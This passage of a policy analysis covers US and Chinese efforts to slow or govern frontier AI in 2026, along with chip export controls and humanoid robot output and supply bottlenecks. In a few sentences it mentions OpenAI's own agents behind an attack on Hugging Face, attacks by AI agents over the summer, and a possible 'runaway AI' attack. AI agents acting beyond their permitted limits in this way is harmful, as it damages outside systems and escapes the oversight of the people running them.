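Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to regulate. A regulator can stop a company from publishing a new one, but it can't recall existing copies or make everyone who downloads a model observe a waiting period. Most users lack the chips to train a frontier model, even with help from an open one, so a waiting period could still slow the leading companies. However, their lead over developers who use open models would shrink.

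Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a 33 percent slowdown would use up that lead in 18 to 36 months, and a 20 percent slowdown would use it up in 30 to 60. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, as the AI Futures Project believes. A waiting period of a year or two therefore seems feasible even without China's agreement, but a permanent one might not be.

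Companies might also move. Building the next data centre in another state is relatively easy, but moving a whole company abroad is harder because it needs its staff, chips and customers. The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating the models companies sell in Europe, wherever they were trained. An American law could do the same, but it would not cover models that a company trains abroad and never sells. The US government could use its control over chip exports to discourage such training.

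Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is unfair to Amodei's earlier proposal, which would have let officials block models only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November principles likewise call for a defined administrative process, though they would let officials block training, not just release.

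Courts can overturn arbitrary decisions by American agencies, but a company that wins after a year can't recover the lost time, which is a real drawback of giving an agency this power. But officials can already restrict a model without explaining themselves, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic shows. A law that required them to give reasons and allow an appeal could make the government more accountable than it is now.

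### Trump, the states and the new Congress

Trump opposes a mandatory slowdown. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", and that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. By "it" he meant superintelligence, a word he uses broadly. Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about the economic effects of slowing down.

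His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he signed an order creating a process for companies to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release. It adds that, after the summer's incidents, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to fast-track AI oversight bills.

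Trump has also tried to limit state regulation. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and states kept passing new ones. A House bill to suspend some state AI laws temporarily was still in committee as of its last recorded action, in December 2025, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*.

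Pre-emption would remove very little delay today, because the state frontier laws cause so little. It would mainly prevent stronger state laws later. If Congress overrode the states without passing its own rules, companies would have no frontier rules to follow, though supporters can reasonably argue that 50 different sets of rules would be a poor way to govern a national industry. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes.

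Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Parekh reports, and will take control in January. Their committee chairs can then hold hearings, demand documents from AI companies and bring bills to a vote. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special AI committee. Casar and Sanders had already urged the party to prioritize their ban if it won.

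Even after the elections, Trump can veto legislation until his term ends in January 2029, and an override needs two-thirds of the votes in each house. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A federal waiting period before 2029 therefore requires either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. It might get some Republican votes, since the former White House adviser Steve Bannon attended the same conference on AI as Sanders in September. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response to Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly.

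Laws requiring incident reporting and independent testing look easier to pass, because companies have already accepted some of both voluntarily. These laws would give the public better information but would not slow companies unless an agency could act on the results. States may move faster on data centres. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher data-centre rules won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. He expects the rules to change the construction boom but not stop it.

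## What the United States and China have agreed

An American waiting period might last a year or two without China's help. A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement between the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their last two meetings produced promises to talk about the dangers of AI. Neither leader has promised to slow its development.

### From nuclear weapons to "joint guardrails"

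In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same point. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, cites this in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* as a precedent for cooperation against a shared danger. The promise required little of either government, since neither much wanted to give that decision to a machine. Both remain free to use AI to find targets or to advise the people who decide.

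Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. The two countries would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's one-page statement also described a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

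*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a government might not know it had anything to report until the damage had spread. The channel is still worth having, because a country attacked by a runaway AI could easily mistake the attack for a deliberate strike.

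In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

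Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that the leaders agreed humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that they agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI to choose targets once an operation had begun and to run small operations alone.

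VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Eight days after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even a clear rule might not achieve much if the human merely approves what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

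Trump also announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

| Date | Subject | American wording | Chinese wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point | Both governments' written accounts |
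| September 2026 | Talks and incidents | Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI"; channel for "SI incidents" | Dialogue on AI; communication mechanism for AI-related incidents | Both governments' written statements |
| November 2026 | Military decisions | No "major military operation" without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control | Bessent's interview; Chinese reports of Xi's remarks |
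| November 2026 | General safety | "Joint guardrails" | Closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks | Trump's press briefing; Chinese reports of Xi's remarks |

None of this limits training, chips or research, and the only deadline was for another meeting. The incident channel resembles the secure lines between officials in the second stage of MIRI's plan, but the slowdown in that plan starts in the fourth stage. An exchange of testing methods could become more useful, since a joint capability threshold would need tests that both governments accept.

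The unwritten promises may not last either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. After Trump leaves office, his successor could reasonably say that a former treasury secretary's television interview is not binding.

### What each government fears

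The United States objects that a slowdown would give away its lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, the day after Amodei published his call for pacing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). At the end of the Washington summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He also did not want to share much, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

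Bessent, who has done more than anyone else in the administration to arrange the talks, takes a similar view of the stakes. He said in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to *MAD problem*. In November he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, slowing down is a security risk, so he can want both an incident channel and a faster American industry.

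The administration also objects to international regulation in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has asked the G20, a forum of large economies, not to govern AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This position rules out a new world regulator, but the two governments could still agree to each regulate their own companies. "Joint guardrails" could mean an agreement of this kind.

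Beijing says it wants more cooperation on AI, so its resistance is less direct. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei asked for a global slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and called for the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips.

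Chinese officials also have older reasons for suspicion. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists tend to distrust deals with a country that has better technology. In the 19th century, foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China, and officials now worry about agreements that could keep China in second place. Some Chinese commentators also suspect that requests for safety data are a way to get technical secrets. American officials have the same worry about China. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

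None of this proves that China would refuse to slow down. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the common belief that China would race on while America paused "complete BS". China's priorities are some evidence for his view. The Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a strategy centred on deploying AI quickly in factories, consumer products, surveillance and the armed forces. A government that cares mainly about using AI would lose less from a limit on training larger models than one whose companies sell the world's best model, and it might accept such a limit if it could keep deploying existing systems. But China's strategy also covers military modernisation and scientific discovery, where better models would be valuable. American leaders have never publicly offered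 a mutual slowdown, so China's response to one remains untested.

### How far ahead the United States is

How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its capability lead. Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put it at two years. He did not explain the basis for these figures. Amodei, who sees his own company's unreleased models but not China's, estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months.

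Epoch AI has made a more systematic estimate with its Capabilities Index. For each score, it measured how long after the first American model reached it the first Chinese model did. In early 2026, it found an average delay of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. This method counts only models that outsiders can test, so it would understate the American lead if American companies keep better models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do. It would also understate the lead if Chinese developers train their models to do especially well on benchmarks.

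The table shows how long each lead would last if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

| Estimated lead | Basis | American companies stop | They slow by a third | They slow by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | Dates of matching index scores | 7 months | 21 months | 35 months |
| 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | Personal judgement | 6 to 12 months | 18 to 36 months | 30 to 60 months |
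| 12 to 24 months (Trump) | No method given | 12 to 24 months | 36 to 72 months | 60 to 120 months |

Anyone who believes Trump's figure should therefore worry less about a slowdown than someone who believes Epoch's. Trump concludes the opposite because he sees the lead as something to protect rather than as time that a slowdown could use. No American government would want to use the whole lead, and a president who insisted on keeping half of it could slow down for only half as long.

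The table may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from if America slowed down. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If China's pace fell by half as much as America's, the gap would close half as fast. Epoch's seven-month gap would then last 42 months instead of 21 if America slowed by a third.

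The United States is further ahead in computing power. Miailhe puts its share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If China's capacity doubled every year, it would reach the present American level in about 2.3 years. But AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold, so a fivefold advantage in chips does not make American models five times better. The article concludes that several countries will inevitably have very powerful AI.

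### Chip controls and cooperation

The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second tier. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that China was "many years behind". Chinese companies have also been renting better chips in other countries' data centres.

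On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, although the new rule was one of the main disputes between the two countries that week.

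Supporters of export controls on chips argue that the controls make a slowdown possible. American companies can slow down without falling behind only while they have a lead, and they keep that lead partly because their rivals have fewer chips. If controls lengthened the lead from 7 months to 12, American companies could slow by a third for three years instead of 21 months before China caught up. Amodei wants controls on both chips and chip-making equipment for this reason. The controls also give Washington something to offer, since China might accept inspections in exchange for better chips but would have little reason to do so if it could already buy them.

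Opponents think the controls destroy the trust that an agreement needs. In the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the difficulty for Beijing. If the United States wants help with frontier safety while it restricts frontier computing, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict with China while undoing progress towards a global safety framework.

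Export controls could also make a later agreement harder to check. Inspectors can count advanced chips today because a handful of companies outside China make them and the machines that produce them. Each year of controls gives China more reason to build a separate supply chain, which foreign auditors would find much harder to trace. Trump made part of this argument in November. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, though he also said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and that he would accept no sales at all.

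Both cases are plausible, but they concern different kinds of slowdown. Controls probably help if the United States plans to slow down alone for a year or two, because the extra lead is useful immediately and China doesn't have to consent. An agreement meant to last a decade would need China's consent, and would give China's own chip industry time to grow. Washington could try to serve both aims by stating what China would have to do to get the controls relaxed. For now, relaxation seems to depend on the age of the chip. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Because Beijing might get the chips just by waiting, this gives it no reason to admit inspectors.

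Trump also wants to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which he presents as a way to keep investment at home. If he succeeded, it would also be harder for companies to avoid an American limit on the pace of AI development by moving abroad, because more of the industry's chips would be within reach of American regulators.

### What other countries could do

The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI. By Miailhe's figures, a pact without the United States and China would leave out about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The European Union has about 5 percent, and all other countries share the rest. Together, the EU and these other countries have two-thirds as much capacity as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States.

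That would be too little to control the pace, but Miailhe thinks it would be enough to earn a role in checking compliance. He suggests a shared research programme modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. These "middle powers" would combine their researchers, budgets and computers. He notes that a network of AI safety institutes, run from Britain, already links the EU with countries such as Japan, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Experts from such a network could test models or inspect data centres if the Americans and Chinese did not trust each other to do it.

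A few smaller countries have more influence than their computing power implies. The Netherlands could stop deliveries of the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Singapore and Malaysia host data centres that the November rule concerns. All four depend on the United States for trade or defence, so using this influence against American wishes would be a large risk.

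Most governments seem more worried about losing access to AI than about how fast it develops. Chatham House reports that middle powers are less willing to accept strict rules because they fear losing access to the best technology, and that many poorer countries put access to chips and data first. It also notes that UN negotiations proceed by consensus, which tends to weaken agreements until everyone can accept them. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States dismisses global AI governance, though those organisations may matter less. He concludes that the two largest powers will need to be directly involved in solving the hard problems.

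### Whether it will take a crisis

Chatham House thinks a durable system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing clearly does governments more political harm than coordinating. Part of its explanation, that AI is a peripheral concern for decision-makers, is out of date, because the American and Chinese presidents have since put AI on the agenda of two summits. They still agreed to very little, which suggests that the rivalry between their countries is a bigger obstacle than inattention.

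The Atlantic Council was slightly more hopeful before the September summit. In the full title of *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), it also advised against counting them out. Both pieces of advice have held up so far. The two leaders have not slowed AI down, but Trump, who was reluctant about new guardrails in September, announced joint ones in November.

That change also gives Chatham House's view some support. It followed the summer's attacks by AI agents and came during a series of technology outages in the United States. The outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, KJZZ reported. The timing doesn't prove that the outages changed his mind, since he had also just lost the midterm elections and wanted results from his trip. If they did, shocks of this size are enough to produce a promise of guardrails, but a binding limit on development would presumably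 take worse shocks.

Liao's view of military AI is close to Chatham House's. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But he thinks governments could prepare now by working out in detail how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which he says nobody has done well enough.

The ozone treaties fit a milder version of the crisis theory. Miailhe notes that the Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. It provided only common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole seven weeks later, and governments agreed on binding cuts in 1987. The alarm came from a measurement, before any mass casualties, and diplomats already had a place to discuss it. The US–China dialogue could provide such a place for AI, although neither country had a military reason to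 keep making CFCs.

A crisis could also push the two countries further apart. If an attack that seemed to come from a Chinese model disabled hospitals across the United States, Congress would be more likely to tighten chip controls than to invite Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. China would probably react the same way to an attack by an American model. The incident channel exists for such cases, but officials would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and how much each government must admit about its own companies' systems.

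## How many humanoid robots are being built, and where supply could be limited

Any limit on humanoid robots would depend mainly on China, which makes nearly all of them. Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry, told reporters in October that the country had produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and would probably pass 100,000 for the year. Chinese companies had released more than 400 models, according to *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台* (李, 2026).

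Independent trackers find about half as many. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the same six months. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Production exceeds sales because makers keep some robots for testing and for collecting training data. This explains at most part of the gap, since a Chinese industry body says more than 40,000 were shipped, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts probably also differ in which small or wheeled machines they include.

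The figures for 2025 also differ. The research firm Omdia put world shipments at just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), while a Chinese industry alliance counted about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to CNMRA.

The table uses Counterpoint's figures, which IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) extends to September. Third-quarter unit numbers are the shares multiplied by 16,000.

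| Maker | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 (43%) | 4,600 (29%) |
| Unitree | 7,000 (31%) | 4,200 (26%) |
| UBTech | About 1,000 (4%) | 3,200 (20%) |
| Galbot | 1,100 (5%) | 800 (5%) |
| Leju | 650 (3%) | Outside the top five |
| Booster Robotics | Outside the top five | 850 (5%) |
| World total | 22,000 | 16,000 |

All six are Chinese. Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025.

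Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid robots to be sold in 2026, for $1.6 billion in revenue, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). That is about $27,000 per robot, twice the price of Unitree's child-sized G1. The average includes both small robots and much more expensive full-size ones. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026).

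### What the robots are doing

More than 60 percent of the robots in Counterpoint's first-half count went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19 percent greeted or guided customers. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, or about 4,000 humanoids in total. These are the workplaces people usually have in mind when they worry about robots taking jobs.

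Many of the others earn money. Chinese companies rent out robots as performers, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 working at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent of shipments had "industrial and commercial" uses, a category that presumably includes performers and guides. On either classification, factory work is a small part of the market. Counterpoint said in December that factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept, and it expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

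### How well they work

Most of the measurements come from the companies that sell the robots.

| Robot and task | Reported result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech's Walker S2, moving and stacking parts | 30 to 50% of a human's productivity | Company estimate; people change its hands between tasks |
| Aitu's robot, loading cloth for sewing | 20 to 30% of a human's efficiency | Company estimate; simple loading work only |
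| Aitu's robot, separating pieces of fabric | 97% success | One product category and one type of fabric |
| PIABOT's G2, electronics factory work | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | One trial |
| PIABOT's G2, seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best, against 18 for a worker | One operation |
| Figure 03, turning parcels label-down | 80,000 parcels in 64 hours | A loop of parcels in Figure's own building |

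The UBTech estimate comes from Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The company hopes to reach 80 percent by 2027. Aitu's efficiency figure comes from 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). Aitu's success rate and both G2 results come from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

An eight-hour trial without a mistake is impressive but short. If the G2 averaged one error every 760 tasks, or three per shift, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 2,283 tasks without one. A 97 percent success rate would mean 68 failures over the same number of tasks, each of which might need a person to step in.

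Figure's robots handled a parcel about every 2.9 seconds, which the company considers close to human speed. But livestream viewers saw them misjudge grips and drop bags, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, where Figure's robots move components into trolleys, a BMW logistics manager said they were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026)).

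Homes are harder because every room and object is different. In September 2026, Koetsier reported in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that chore success improved sixfold after Figure began paying people to film themselves doing housework. The success rate must therefore have started below 17 percent.

The robots' low speeds mean they take longer to earn back their price. Aitu said in July that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its present efficiency. If a garment worker costs $6 an hour, a $27,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed saves $1.50 an hour. It would have to run day and night for about two years to earn back its price, so Aitu is presumably counting on a cheaper robot or on other savings. Where labour costs $30 an hour, the same robot would need only five months of nonstop work. Yet Chinese customers account for more than 85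 percent of demand, which suggests that wages are not driving most purchases so far.

### Parts that could serve as control points

A part makes a good control point if few companies can produce it, robot makers can't easily replace it, and other industries don't need it.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it | Value as a control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Move the joints | Often the robot makers themselves, including Unitree and Tesla | Low |
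| Precision gears and screws | Turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China), Schaeffler (Germany) and others | Moderate, until rivals catch up |
| Magnets | Make small motors powerful | China makes roughly 90 percent of the strongest kind | High for China, low for other governments |
| Hands | Grip and turn objects | Robot makers and specialists such as Inspire Robots (China) and Shadow Robot (Britain) | Low |
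| Sensors | Measure distance, force and touch | Many suppliers to the phone and car industries | Low |
| Onboard chips | Run the control software | Nvidia and others design them; TSMC and Samsung manufacture many of them | Moderate |
| Control models | Turn camera images into movements | Figure, AgiBot, Google, Nvidia and others | Low once anyone can download a good one |

Magnets are the clearest case. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export rules on magnets had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Magnets are not scarce, though, since the world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. If each robot needs 3 kilograms, 100,000 robots would use 300 tonnes, and 10 million would use at most about 15 percent of annual production. A government that restricted total magnet production to limit robots would therefore also hurt makers of electric cars and wind turbines. To avoid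 that, it would have to control who buys the magnets.

Governments outside China have more influence over onboard chips, because few factories can make advanced ones. The companies that would report sales of training chips could also report sales of onboard chips. However, cars and drones use similar chips, and a robot in a factory could run on weaker hardware or take instructions from a computer elsewhere in the building.

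China depends less and less on foreign suppliers for everything else. An executive at a Shenzhen robot company told state television that his firm buys more than 90 percent of its key parts in China, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). But Lian Jye Su of Omdia says China's traditional robot makers still need components from the United States and elsewhere, according to Soha. Both claims can be true, since the parts the firm buys abroad may include those that are hardest to replace. China's new export licences for some robots also cover certain joints, hand-control systems and training software, so Beijing seems to think other countries would struggle to copy these.

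### Why robots are harder to limit than AI chips

Robot production has no bottleneck comparable to the few factories that make advanced AI chips. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half* (2026) reports that China's market regulator recorded 116,000 new businesses in the sector in the first half of 2026. Most of them probably don't build complete robots.

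The five largest makers still account for about 85 percent of shipments, so a regulator in Beijing could limit most of the industry today by dealing with only those companies. But their market shares change quickly. AgiBot and Unitree's combined share fell from 74 percent in the first half of the year to 55 percent in the third quarter, mainly because UBTech delivered roughly three times as many robots in that quarter as in the whole first half. If a regulator had capped only AgiBot and Unitree, their customers might have switched to UBTech.

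Robots are easier to observe than chips once they are in use, because workers, customers and rival companies see them and they need regular repairs. But estimates of output differ by a factor of two, which shows that robots are hard to count even when nobody has a reason to hide any. A cap would need a legal definition of a humanoid and a register of machines. The Chinese ministry is planning a monitoring system for the industry, which could provide some of the information.

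### How fast output could grow

If output starts at *N* robots a year and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches a target *T* after ln(*T*/*N*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table uses *N* = 100,000, the official expectation for 2026.

| Yearly growth | Years to 1 million a year | Years to 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 210% | 2.0 | 4.1 |

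The rows for 25 and 100 percent are illustrations. The highest rate is the growth Counterpoint forecasts for 2026, when it expects shipments to pass 50,000. Sustaining that rate for four years would be extraordinary for any industry. Growth of about 70 percent a year is closer to what forecasters expect. Smart Analytics Global predicts 500,000 shipments in 2030, which implies 70 percent a year from its 2026 figure. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, or 73 percent a year, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 worldwide.

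The forecasters rely on similar evidence, so their close agreement is weaker support for the figures than it appears. Morgan Stanley cites commercial trials, government support and reports from suppliers. It counts only sales to outside customers, so it would miss the more than 20,000 robots that the carmaker BYD planned to build for its own factories in 2026. Its forecast for this year rose from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000 within six months. In late 2025, Counterpoint expected growth of 69.7 percent a year until 2030 (聯合新聞網's *Counterpoint Research調查 全球人形機器人出貨量CAGR達69.7%*), and it now expects three times that rate for 2026.

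Companies, by contrast, have overestimated how many robots they would ship. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), but by September it had shipped about 14,300.

Forecasts of what humanoid robots will do look less reliable than forecasts of how many there will be. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of the robots installed in 2027, but factories and warehouses took 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

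Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years applies to a different scenario, in which AGI has already solved the control problem. In that case, past sales would be little help in predicting future ones, and the limit on supply would be how quickly factories could make the parts.

### What speeds deployment up and what holds it back

Garment factories can't find enough workers. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says far more people leave the trade each year than robots replace. China's whole workforce is shrinking, and the government also hopes that robots will help care for the elderly. Other rich and ageing countries have the same motive to adopt robots, and their higher wages strengthen it.

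Industrial policy probably matters more now. Beijing has told local governments to give robot start-ups land and offices, and has ordered banks to lend to them on easy terms. A national programme aims to be able to deploy robots at a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, and officials say they are testing them in more than 300 kinds of work. Manufacturers also fear falling behind. UBTech's chief brand officer suggested that BYD would be at a disadvantage if Tesla started using its own humanoids on the production line first.

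Armies are another likely customer. China's commerce ministry says that some of the legged robots now subject to its controls could do reconnaissance or dispose of explosives, according to Global Times (2026). A government that expects its rivals to use such machines will want its army to be exempt from any cap, as armies usually are.

The main limit is that the robots aren't good enough yet. Dust and reflections confuse their cameras, continuous work overheats them and wears out their joints, and a robot that has learned to handle one fabric may fail with another. A journalist visiting the carmaker Zeekr's factory found no humanoids at work because engineers had taken them back to the laboratory for adjustment.

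Training data is also scarce, because there is no equivalent of the internet for physical skills. A new training centre in Cixi, in eastern China, has 40 robots and expects them to produce a little over 90 hours of useful practice a day in total, or about two and a quarter hours each. However, setting up a robot for a task it has already learned can be much faster. AgiBot took four months to set up its first factory workstation, but only one to two weeks to set up copies of it. If that holds across many factories, deployment could speed up sharply once a robot can do a common task well.

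Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong of MIT calls them a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", and General Motors is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs. A cap that covered only humanoids would encourage more companies to try legless robots. Safety is another obstacle for robots with legs, because they are supposed to work among people and can fall on them, whereas factories usually keep industrial robots behind fences. There are no common safety standards yet, so each installation costs more.

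### Whether a cap would make any difference soon

When a ceiling on robot production would start to limit output depends on what it counts. A ceiling of 100,000 robots a year in China would limit output in 2027 if the ministry's figures are right and production keeps growing. If Counterpoint's count is right and production grows 70 percent a year, the ceiling would not limit output until 2028. If it applied only to robots for factories and warehouses, and these buyers took 18 percent of 60,000 robots in 2026, their purchases would take about four years to reach the ceiling at the same growth rate.

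The effect on employment would be tiny for most of that period. Under Smart Analytics Global's projection, makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. Even if all of them were still working at the end of 2030, there would be about one for every 3,000 human workers in the world. Local caps could matter sooner, since one city or industry might receive a large share of the robots.

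For now, China could probably slow deployment more effectively by ending its support than by legally limiting robots. According to Jacobs, most humanoid deployments in the country are state-funded pilots and concept tests, which would shrink without that funding. Beijing seems unlikely to withdraw it while it treats the industry as a strategic priority. A cap in the United States or Europe would have little effect on world output, because most humanoid robots are made and sold elsewhere.

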